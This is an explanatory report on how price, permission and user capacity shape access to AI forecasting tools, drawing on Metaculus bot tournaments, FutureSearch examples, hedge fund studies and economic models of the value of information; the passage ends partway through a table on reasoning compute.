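# Cost and access asymmetries in AI-powered reasoning and forecasting tools

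## The tools, the actors and the three barriers between them

AI forecasting and reasoning tools estimate how likely future events are, research hard questions and piece together public evidence. Most of them combine a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with a program that guides it through a research task. An individual can buy a forecast from one for a few dollars. The strongest versions can cost far more, require skilled users, or be available only to the companies that built them and a few chosen partners. This matters for AI policy because the companies and governments that develop the most capable AI can usually afford such tools, while many of the regulators, campaign groups and small research bodies that monitor them have modest budgets. Cheap public tools might close that gap or leave it as wide as before.

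### From a question to a probability

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger tried a tool from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. The blogger wanted to know the chances of success for a project, started by some Silicon Valley philanthropists, to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. "Success" could mean many things, so the question became whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had started three subagents (separate model runs that each handle part of the task) and had read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned a 7% probability, an explanation and 212 sources, for $8 in credits.

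The explanation listed conditions that would all have to be met: medicine would have to deal with more than 200 viruses, products would have to pass trials and reach the public in time, and people would have to keep using nasal sprays against a mild illness. A rival tool from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The similarity of the three forecasts is reassuring, but they can't be checked until 2040.

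FutureSearch has published the steps of a run from 26 February 2026 on questions from the US exchange Kalshi. One question was whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have a top-ranked model that year. A research agent first established the current situation. Five more then researched, in parallel, base rates (how often similar things had happened), the main factors, the opinions of experts and markets, the best case for yes, and the best case for no. Three model runs each estimated the probability from the whole dossier. Google's Gemini gave 62%, and two runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus gave 78% and 82%. The system reported the median, 78%, against a market price of 50%. Research and forecasting cost about $0.60 a question.

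Much of the 28-point gap may have come from the wording of Kalshi's rules rather than from something the market had missed. One Opus run gave most weight to evidence that an xAI model had already held first place in January, and put the chance that the rules would count this at roughly 60%. Wording causes this kind of problem often enough that FutureSearch wrote a guide to it, *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*. Its example is "Will Waymo expand to London?", where the answer depends on whether expansion means a press release, a testing permit or a first paying passenger, which would come months apart. The guide advises users to name the event that counts, the deadline and the document that would prove it. FutureSearch still leaves much of this work to the customer, whereas *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes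 a tool that would turn a vague question into several precise ones and choose among them with the user's help.

### The parts of the system

An AI model is a program that developers usually create by training it on data, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without restriction.

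The scaffold is the program around the model that makes it search, run several times, check itself and combine the answers. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, defines the scaffold to include the standing instructions, the code that operates tools and the code that extracts the answer, but not the model's weights. An AI forecaster consists of a model and a scaffold, which can have different owners. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes the code and prompts of its own simple bots, but many of the models those bots call belong to companies.

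Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer, as opposed to the power used to train it. Scaffolds use a lot of it, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) explains why for a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Single runs are unstable because an agent can miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate, or produce an outlier by chance. The system therefore sends several agents to research the question separately. A supervisor agent looks for where they disagree and searches again to settle those points. A statistical correction then pushes the result away from 50%, because language models hedge and may give 60% where 85% would be right.

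*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested a version in which ten agents could make up to six searches each and the supervisor three more, for up to 63 searches per question. An xAI system in the same test averaged eight separate forecasts without a supervisor. Combining runs is now common practice. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners of the Fall 2025 bot tournament did so.

Other sources of foresight need no AI. A public forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, collects forecasts from many people and shows the combined probability for free. A prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, trades contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a one-dollar contract that sells for 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis of public or purchasable evidence, such as satellite images, company filings and social media posts. It mostly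 concerns what an organisation is doing now, and why. An automated version would check a news story against stored facts about the people involved and draft the likely motives, with evidence for each.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

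An average Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were, so a forecaster who answers only easy ones will score well. Peer scores deal with this by comparing forecasters on the same questions, and higher is better. Metaculus describes the head-to-head version as essentially a difference in log scores, where a log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If one forecaster said 70%, another said 50%, and the event happened, the first forecaster's log score would be about 0.34 higher, using natural logarithms. Metaculus also engages hand-picked people, called Pro Forecasters, to answer around 100 questions in each bot tournament as a human benchmark. Leading AI forecasters now come close to the Pro Forecasters' level.

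Waiting for events is slow, so developers also run backtests, which use questions whose answers are already known. Epoch AI's *BTF 3* describes a backtest in which the AI researches each question in a frozen snapshot of the internet. A backtest is valid only if no information from after the cutoff date leaks in, and Alur and colleagues found that surprisingly hard to guarantee.

### Price, permission and capacity

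Price is the most obvious barrier. FutureSearch's *Forecast* documentation lists $0.25 to $3 for a low-effort forecast and $2 to $5 for a high-effort one. Almost anyone can afford a single forecast at those prices, but a watchdog that refreshed 200 high-effort forecasts every week would spend between $20,800 and $52,000 a year. The best product on sale can also become more expensive while the price of a given level of performance falls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year from 2021 to 2025, depending on the task. FutureSearch's high-effort forecasts, however, have risen from the $1.20 listed on an earlier price page from mid-2026.

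Permission is a separate barrier from money. Under a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to chosen companies, agencies or testers, and others can't get it even if they can pay. Developers can also use this control to support oversight through differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders or overseers a capability earlier or more fully than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that governments can encourage AI companies to offer early and discounted access for work that protects society. Open weights remove the need to ask for access. For example, the Qwen3.5 family, which appeared in February 2026, included small models with compressed variants that people could run on their own machines.

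Capacity covers what the user must bring: a well-made question, facts that a search won't find, the judgment to spot a bad answer, and the authority to act on a good one. FutureSearch gives the example of a business considering a price rise. Given no background, the tool forecast between 660 and 22,000 subscribers if the price stayed the same. After it was given two sentences about current subscribers, cancellations and new sign-ups, it narrowed the range to between 1,900 and 2,480. FutureSearch offers this as an illustration, and a narrower range is not always more accurate, but an organisation that doesn't keep such records can't give the tool this information.

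Acting on the answer can be harder still. The blogger who asked about colds also asked two AI forecasters for the chances of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, a cautious user whose movement has put its money and energy into such a treaty, kept hoping for one and did not change plans, reasoning that the tools were probably not good at questions this unusual. That may be correct, since forecasters' track records come mostly from short-term questions with clear outcomes.

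### Who the actors are

A cautious actor is a body that wants to verify, slow or limit risky AI development. A racing actor is a company or state that mainly wants to develop more capable AI before its rivals do. Many users are neither, and all three groups include both rich and poor members.

| Actor | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | Very large | Racing, with some checking of its own systems |
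| Powerful state | Very large | Racing and caution, often in different agencies |
| Government safety institute | Large for a public body | Caution |
| Watchdog or campaign group | Usually small | Caution |
| Hedge fund | Large | Profit |
| Hobbyist trader or student bot builder | Small | Profit, prizes or curiosity |

The UK AI Security Institute has enough money to make grants, but its funding is small compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seed grants from the institute of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in all, for projects that safeguard societal systems. OpenAI is involved in both building AI and funding resilience to it. Its Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, while the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical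 work on resilience to AI. OpenAI has also signed a European code that commits it to track and report serious incidents.

Users with no cautious aim range from Bridgewater, which is rich, to a founder who told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a claim about his own product. Cautious groups use forecasts too. For *AI risk and policy forecasts*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, worked with Metaculus and its Pro Forecasters on questions about AI policy in a workshop of around 20 people. FutureSearch's documentation covers both kinds of customer. One worked example shows a family foundation deciding how much to give ControlAI, which collects lawmakers' names for a campaign statement, and another guide explains how to find profitable trades. A discount for small users would therefore help hobbyist traders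 as much as watchdog groups, and a rule that kept a model from all outsiders would exclude safety institutes as well as hedge funds.

### The case on each side

Few studies test directly whether these tools favour the rich and the fast, so the arguments on both sides combine measurements of individual factors with inference about their overall effect. On one view, the advantage goes to whoever can spend the most, because good forecasts take many runs and every run costs money. A large company can put thousands of questions a day through the best system, add private data that no outsider has, and employ people to turn the answers into decisions. If it built the strongest model, it needs nobody's permission to use it. Arriving first also matters, because an edge shrinks as others acquire it. The founder with the $2 million said that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that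 people with similar systems were now competing with him for the rest. An early lead could also help its holder get further ahead, if Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* is right that anyone who devotes enough computing power to the task will be able to build strong tools quickly. A regulator that gets the same tool a year later will get its analysis after others have already made the decision.

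The opposite view is that cheap tools most help those who had the least before. Big companies and intelligence agencies always had analysts, but small charities did not, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the human alternative to its $8 forecast would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Restrictions may give only a short lead, since a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A public forecast helps everyone who reads it, whoever paid for it. A regulator needs sound estimates on a few questions, early enough to act, and doesn't have to beat a company on every question. Extra spending may also stop improving accuracy at some point, because part of the future is chance. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully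 outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, the richest actors will soon be paying a great deal for slightly more accuracy, and a watchdog with a modest subscription will know nearly as much.

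## When better information gives one side an advantage

A watchdog whose forecasts are slightly worse than a company's may lose nothing or may lose most of the time, depending on what the two use the forecasts for. Some decisions only need a forecast good enough to pick the right action, and a rival's accuracy doesn't affect the result. In trading and other contests, the reward goes to whoever is more accurate, so even a small gap can lead to large losses.

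### Decisions with a threshold

Economists who study the value of forecasts often use the cost-loss model. In this model, someone can pay C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose a regulator can inspect a data centre for $10,000, and an inspection would reliably prevent an incident costing $100,000. Inspecting a site is worthwhile only if its risk of an incident is above 10%. If the regulator knows only that 8% of sites have incidents, it shouldn't inspect any of them, and incidents cost it an average of $8,000 per site. Now suppose a forecast sorts the sites into two equal groups, with risks of 2% and 14%. The regulator leaves the first group alone, at an average cost of $2,000 per site, and inspects the second, at $10,000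 per site. The overall average falls to $6,000.

| What the regulator knows | What it does | Average cost per site |
|---|---|---|
| Every site has an 8% risk | Inspects none | 8 |
| Half have 2%, half have 14% | Inspects the 14% group | 6 |
| Half have 2%, a quarter 12%, a quarter 16% | Inspects the 12% and 16% groups | 6 |
| Exactly which sites will have incidents | Inspects those sites | 0.8 |

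Splitting the 14% group into 12% and 16% is worth nothing, because both numbers are above the threshold and no decision changes. A split into 4% and 24% would be worth paying for, because the regulator could stop inspecting the 4% sites and its average cost would fall to 4.5.

Accuracy scores don't show this difference. In the example, the expected Brier score improves from 0.0736 with a blanket 8% to 0.0700 with two groups and 0.0698 with three. The first improvement looks tiny but cuts the regulator's costs by a quarter. For another regulator, which faces a loss of only 20 and so has a threshold of 50%, neither improvement is worth anything. Errors of the same size can also differ in cost. A tool that is wrong by seven points costs the first regulator 2 per site if it reports 5% when the true risk is 12%, but nothing if it reports 30% when the true risk is 37%.

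The useful forecast saves 2% of the possible loss. With $100,000 at stake, that is $2,000 a site, several hundred times the price of a high-effort forecast from FutureSearch. A company with $100 million at stake could reasonably pay up to $2 million for the same information, so large organisations have reason to spend more. But their spending doesn't make the small organisation's forecast less useful. For example, the regulator's average cost would still be 6 even if a company could foresee every incident perfectly.

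### Contests

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the one who is closer on more of them wins a prize. One forecaster has a 55% chance of being closer on any single question, which is barely better than a coin toss. But that forecaster wins the prize about 63% of the time over 11 independent questions, about 84% over 101, and more than 99% over 1,001. The prize depends only on relative accuracy, so even excellent forecasts can lose to slightly better ones.

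This arithmetic assumes the questions are independent, and in practice they often aren't. A hundred questions about one election may all depend on the same polling error, and if they behave like 11 separate questions, the better forecaster's chance of winning falls back to 63%. An actor that makes thousands of unrelated bets is in the best position to turn a slight edge into a near-certain win. A trading firm fits this description much better than a ministry that makes a few large decisions a year.

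When two contestants' tools improve equally, neither gains an advantage over the other, though both have paid for the improvement. Neither can safely stop paying, since the one that stops will fall behind. By contrast, two regulators that both buy the useful forecast in the inspection example both save money.

### Private profit and public value

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that advance knowledge can be very profitable for its owner and worth nothing to society. He distinguished discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is knowing early what everyone will find out anyway. His example of foreknowledge is knowing tomorrow's weather. Most of what AI forecasters produce is also foreknowledge, which is valuable only if someone has it in time.

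His example is an economy with one good, corn. Everyone has 100 units now. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn in either case. One person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. That person sells their claims to bad-harvest corn, which will be worthless, for the equivalent of 40 units of corn today, and uses the proceeds to buy claims to 133 more units of good-harvest corn. Next year this person has 333 units instead of 200, and everyone else has 133 fewer in total.

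If everyone learns the forecast before trading, nobody gains from it. Prices adjust at once, nobody will buy claims that the forecast shows to be worthless, and each person ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. The group as a whole shouldn't pay anything for the forecast, though each member would pay a lot to be the only one who had it.

Public foreknowledge becomes valuable once people can change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now for 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come if the year is good or if it is bad. At the original prices, everyone chooses the bad year. A public forecast of a good harvest makes them all switch, and each gains 2.5 units. If only one person has the forecast, it is worth 137.5 units to them. That person still produces for the bad year, because it is more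 profitable to sell claims to bad-year corn, which will be worthless, to people who don't know the forecast. The private incentive to get the forecast is therefore far greater than its benefit to society.

Several things limit the private gain from better information. People can only bet the wealth they have, and they can't easily sell a secret forecast, since anyone could claim to have one. Most events also have no market. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, could in theory have made a fortune by betting on cotton prices and land, but many other things might have moved those prices. Traders who have already placed a bet have a reason to publish their information to move prices in their favor, so the public gets the forecast, but only after the traders have bet on it.

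The model assumes perfect markets and nearly identical people, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to AI policy. Its distinction between trading and production is more useful. Suppose someone forecasts that a certain kind of AI system will soon be able to help with cyberattacks. The forecast has public value if software companies can fix their products first. If people can only use it to buy or sell shares in security firms, it mostly transfers money between traders.

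### Who might gain

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden expects frontier AI companies and governments to have a big advantage when AI that can do most human work first arrives, because they will have the newest models and algorithms and can use them to build better forecasting and analysis tools. He thinks wide and rapid access to such tools is probably good. He adds that if the tools are powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

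How much a delay matters depends on the decision. In the inspection example, a regulator that gets the useful forecast a year late pays 8 per site instead of 6 for that year, which is a real but limited loss. In a contest over a law or a contract, the matter may be closed after a year. Delay also makes it harder to check forecasts in time. An opposition party can't tell whether the government's forecast is honest if the party's own tools are too weak to repeat the analysis, and the government may have acted on the forecast by the time the party catches up.

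Finnveden still wants the companies to be well informed. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by people who don't want one, and he thinks his estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. On this view, a better forecaster inside an AI company helps everyone, because the company will avoid a mistake that would have hurt it as well.

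Finnveden's argument works for disasters that would ruin the developers too, provided that they currently underestimate the risk. It is much less persuasive where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because the problem there is the company's incentives, which no forecast will fix. Suppose that a company can prevent an accident for 10, and that the accident would cost society 100 but the company only 30. Prevention is worthwhile for the company only if the chance of an accident is above 33% (10/30), but for society it is worthwhile above 10%. If a reliable forecast puts the chance at 14%, the company will still go ahead without prevention, even though society would benefit from it.

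In February 2026 Forethought warned that forecasting tools could make the rich richer, as those who can afford the strongest foresight use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. The warning applies if performance keeps improving as users spend more on inference compute. Even then, people outmanoeuvre each other in contests. A charity deciding whether to prepare for a flood isn't worse off because a bank has a more expensive forecast of the same flood.

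The same piece predicts benefits from broad distribution, partly through common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. When many people have similar analyses, it becomes harder to exploit their ignorance or manipulate the public story. Suppose a company tells lawmakers that a safety rule would force it to move abroad, and several trusted tools put the chance at 3%. If each lawmaker has seen the forecast privately, some may still go along with the company because they think their colleagues believe its claim. Once they all know that they have all seen the forecast, the threat has much less influence.

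Common knowledge requires more than access, however, because the lawmakers also have to trust the tools, and a company with its own tool might present a different number. Forethought expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organisations, since the tools may take a lot of time to use well and need large computing budgets. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through search engines or news reports. So "broad distribution" may for some years mean distribution among organisations, and the result would depend on whether these included newspapers and watchdogs.

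Forethought's later piece calls the worst outcome "epistemic power concentration". Whoever has the best tools uses the information to get better financial or political results, then uses those results to stay ahead in information. The piece lists this among its lesser concerns, behind tools that mislead in ways nobody notices and public trust in the wrong tools. It also says that compute is "more symmetrically available" than editorial judgement, but in context this is less encouraging for small organisations than it sounds.

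Building software that tracks misinformation now takes editorial judgement and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible actors tend to have more of both. If AI takes over the development work, anyone with enough computing power can build such software, including people who want to spread falsehoods. Responsible builders would then lose their advantage over irresponsible ones. This doesn't mean that rich and poor would have equal access to compute, and Forethought says elsewhere in the same piece that the best tools may go to those with a lot of money.

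### What hedge funds gained from AI

Epistemic power becomes concentrated only if better tools bring in money or influence and the lead lasts long enough for those gains to produce the next lead. If a fund earned an extra 3% every year and reinvested it, it would have 34% more capital after ten years than an otherwise identical fund. Hedge funds are a good place to look for this because US rules require large investors to disclose their shareholdings every quarter.

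Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, studied 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024. They couldn't observe who was using AI, so they inferred it from trades. They had ChatGPT read earnings call transcripts and answer 14 questions about each company holding the call, such as whether it expected its revenue to rise. Then they measured how much better they could explain each fund's trades when they added ChatGPT's answers to ordinary financial data, and called the improvement the fund's reliance on generative AI.

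By this measure, about 21% of the funds were using generative AI in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 funds from the sample gave similar figures, 21% and 63%. Reliance had no clear link with returns before mid-2022. Afterwards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points more risk-adjusted return per quarter, or about 2 to 4 points a year. An earlier draft by Sheng and colleagues put the annual figure at 1.8 to 3.5 points. The paper has since appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies*, according to Ivy College of Business' *Generative AI and Asset Management*, a notice from one author's university. The notice describes the gain as adopters' lead over non-adopters, but the main test compares funds with higher and lower reliance.

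Large, older and more active fund companies earned significantly more when they relied on AI, while small, young and less active ones did not, and the differences between the groups were also statistically significant. Results were mixed for asset managers that run no hedge funds, and their raw returns fell. Staff seem to explain part of these differences. Among funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation rise in reliance on AI was associated with quarterly returns 1.32 points higher, compared with 0.25 points for other funds. Almost anyone could afford ChatGPT, so its price can't explain why the small funds gained less.

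How far to trust these numbers depends on the reliance measure. Goyal (2025), in conference comments also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*, pointed out that adding variables to this kind of model can only improve its fit, so every fund appears to rely on ChatGPT at least a little. A fund that did the opposite of what ChatGPT suggested would also get a high score. He wondered why reliance was so low before 2022, since good managers and a good AI should have picked many of the same shares even before managers had AI. He still believed the central result.

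His first point is serious. Adding 14 columns of random numbers to a model of 75 trades would improve its fit by about 0.19 on average, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and the average reliance score in the study is 0.26. A fund that trades few shares could therefore score highly without using AI, and if such funds did well after 2022 for some other reason, the study would wrongly attribute their returns to AI. Two further tests in the August 2025 draft help address these problems. In one, trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals earned an average of 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that didn't. In the other, returns also improved for early adopters identified by a statistical test that accounts for the number of trades. A real gain is the most likely explanation, but its size is uncertain. The study also measures returns on the disclosed shares, which can differ from what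 a fund's investors earned.

The evidence is better on whether a lead lasts. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who classified 7,896 US hedge funds by whether their strategy descriptions mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices. Before 2017, the AI-driven funds beat the others by about half a percentage point a month. After that, the researchers found no statistically significant lead, even for funds that had adopted AI early.

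The two studies are compatible because they cover different kinds of funds over different periods. Chen and colleagues looked at funds that trade on machine-learning signals, often in currencies, bonds and other liquid markets, with data going back to 2005. Sheng and colleagues looked mainly at stock pickers who use a chatbot to read documents, and had only nine quarters of data after the technology arrived. The newer advantage may well fade in the same way, and there are already signs of this in share dealers' prices. Dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that some customers know more than they do. Sheng and colleagues found that in 2022 this gap was wider for shares that AI-reliant funds traded heavily, especially on days when companies reported earnings. By 2024, when most funds used AI, the effect on those days had gone.

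It is less clear whether AI makes funds trade alike. This matters because an advantage should disappear faster when everyone finds the same one. The 2025 abstract of the Chen study, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, reported that AI funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds. NBER's 2026 summary reports the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.021 between AI funds and 0.124 between other funds.

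The evidence supports the idea that better tools can concentrate epistemic power by giving some firms an advantage, but it mostly counts against that advantage lasting. Better tools made money, and they made more for firms that were already large and well staffed. The lead then shrank as others copied the tools, which took years in one case and perhaps two years in the other. But a firm that loses in finance can try again when the market opens the next day. A company that used a two-year lead to shape a law or secure most of the supply of advanced chips could keep the benefit long after its rivals had bought the same tool.

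### When cautious actors have to compete

The split between threshold decisions and contests partly matches the split between cautious and racing actors. A safety institute deciding which models to test first, or a government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines, needs to be right about the world but doesn't need to be more right than anyone else. An AI company competing for customers, chips and researchers gains from knowing things before its rivals do. If the match were complete, cheap tools would give cautious actors most of what they need.

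The division no longer holds when the regulator's decision concerns someone who can react. In the inspection example, the owners of the 14% sites would prefer not to be inspected. If they have the same forecaster, they can find out which public evidence raises their score and remove it until their sites look like all the others. The regulator is then left with a blanket 8% and loses its saving of 2. Inspection has become a contest, though the regulator never wanted one, and evidence that companies can't easily remove or alter becomes more valuable than a better model.

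Litigation is also a contest, but a more accurate estimate helps one side even if the other side's is better still. Suppose an agency sues a company for 100 and a trial would cost each side 5. The company uses its tools to estimate, correctly, that the agency has a 70% chance of winning, but the agency thinks it has 50%. The agency will settle for anything above 45, when it should hold out for at least 65. The company would pay up to 75 but can settle for 46. If a cheap tool raises the agency's estimate to 65%, the agency will refuse anything below 60. The company's estimate is still better, but the agency's minimum is now 5 too low instead of 20.

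In lobbying, good forecasts may even help the poorer side more. If only five of 20 undecided lawmakers are open to persuasion, a company with a large staff can meet all 20 without knowing which five they are. A campaign group that can afford only five meetings will reach one or two of the right people if it chooses at random, and all five if it has a perfect forecast. The group's gain may not last, because the company can respond by sending more people to the same five offices. And if the company learns about a planned bill months before the group does, it can help write the bill.

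Negotiations over AI itself are harder to judge. If two companies or countries both underestimate a shared danger, accurate forecasts should make a deal easier, as Finnveden's argument about unforced errors implies. But Hirshleifer also showed that people who dislike risk may pay to keep a forecast from coming out before they trade, because it turns a risk they could have shared into a known loss for some of them. Similarly, two rivals that each think they have an even chance of winning the AI race might both accept a limit on development as insurance against losing. If a trusted public forecast gives one of them a 90% chance of winning, that rival has much less reason to sign.

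## What an accurate forecast costs in computing power and money

The best public evidence on what accurate forecasts cost comes from Metaculus' tournaments for AI forecasting bots. A season lasts about four months and, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, has $50,000 in prizes. Developers enter bots that answer several hundred questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices, before anyone knows the outcomes. Metaculus then asks the developers how they built their bots and what they spent. The leading bots typically cost a dollar or two per question to run, and as a team they now forecast about as well as a team of professionals.

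### What winning bots cost to run

Thirty-nine developers, including 29 prize winners, answered Metaculus's Fall 2025 survey. The winners' bots made about 28 model calls per question, while the others made 7. Metaculus found that winners usually split these calls between research, forecasting, criticizing the draft forecast and combining the results. Among the winners, the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question and the bottom half about $0.50. Answering all 327 questions of the following season would cost about $458 at the higher rate and $164 at the lower.

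These are correlations, and spending may not have caused the better scores. A developer who pays for more model calls may also be more careful, and careless mistakes can lose many points. The maker of nostreambot, a leading open-source bot, lost 80 points on one question because of a bug in the units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. For comparison, only 91 points separated sixth place from seventh in the Spring 2026 season. Winners also had to fill in the survey to get their prizes, but others could ignore it, so the ten non-winners who replied may not be typical.

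The pattern was weaker a season later. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers the Spring 2026 survey, reports that a bot's score had a correlation of 0.17 with its cost per question and 0.20 with its number of model calls. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, and none had a statistically significant link with the score after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, one or two of 33 useless features would pass the usual threshold by chance. But only 39 bots had usable cost data, so a rough 95% interval for the correlation between cost and score runs from about −0.15 to 0.46. Spending might have no effect or might matter a fair amount.

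Development time had almost no correlation with score in the fall (r = 0.08), and the top ten bots included one that took under 40 hours to build and others that took more than four months of full-time work. Some work was still necessary, since most non-winners had put in very little time and everyone who reported 80 hours or more won a prize. In the spring the correlation rose to 0.32, but it was not significant after correction.

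Cost had a more obvious effect in early 2025, when Wilson and Bash reported that most entrants avoided o1, then a leading OpenAI model, because it was too expensive. Metaculus's own bot used o1 with a simple prompt and came first. By the fall, 34 of the 39 developers in the survey were using frontier models, so a better model no longer gave a bot an advantage and the scaffold mattered more. The five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of model progress.

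Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* more recently estimated a shorter lag, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If these trends continue, an organisation that can't afford a specialised tool could get the same accuracy from a general model six to nine months later.

Some good scaffolds are free, so waiting may not be necessary. Nostreambot came 11th of 173 bots in Spring 2026, and its licence lets anyone copy and change the code. Metaculus publishes a simpler template that a developer can set up in under an hour. Metaculus's best simple bot fell from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026, which is still near the top tenth of the field.

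### Level with the professionals

In Spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of those questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

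The teams' head-to-head score on a question is the difference between their log scores, multiplied by 100. A score of −20 means that if the Pros gave the true outcome an 80% chance, the bots gave it about 65%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
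| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |

The spring interval includes a Pro lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the bots only 0.26 points behind the next season, which is too small a change from the spring to mean much. Individual Pros remain harder to beat than the averages suggest. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

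These results don't isolate the effect of money. The questions, models and scaffolds changed each season, so the jump from −20 to −1.25 could have several causes. The first four seasons show no steady improvement.

Hobbyists can reach this level. They made seven of the top ten bots in the Spring 2026 tournament, including two of the top three. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the three best outside developers were hobbyists or students, just ahead of the startups. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered the Spring survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. Those models were very expensive to train, but each user pays only a tiny share of that cost.

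People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In the Spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. While the summer Cup was under way, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it. On 5 September 2026 a bot became the first AI to win the Cup, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, had spent less than 150 hours on the bot and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

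This is good evidence that a small budget can be enough, but it only weakly suggests that a large one is useless. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. There are also many more hobbyists than startups. If 50 hobbyists' bots and four startups' bots are equally good, a hobbyist will come first 93% of the time because hobbyists have more entries. A hobbyist will often come first even if the startups' bots are slightly better.

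Both competitions also cover events a few months away at most. Whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters more generally is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that it probably has on one benchmark, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees.

### What extra computing power buys

Metaculus came close to isolating the effect of inference compute on forecasts by running its own bots on eight models, once with standard settings and once with more reasoning. The bots all used the same prompt and made five forecasts per question. The version with more reasoning did better in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256.

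| Model | Average peer score, standard reasoning | Average peer score, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

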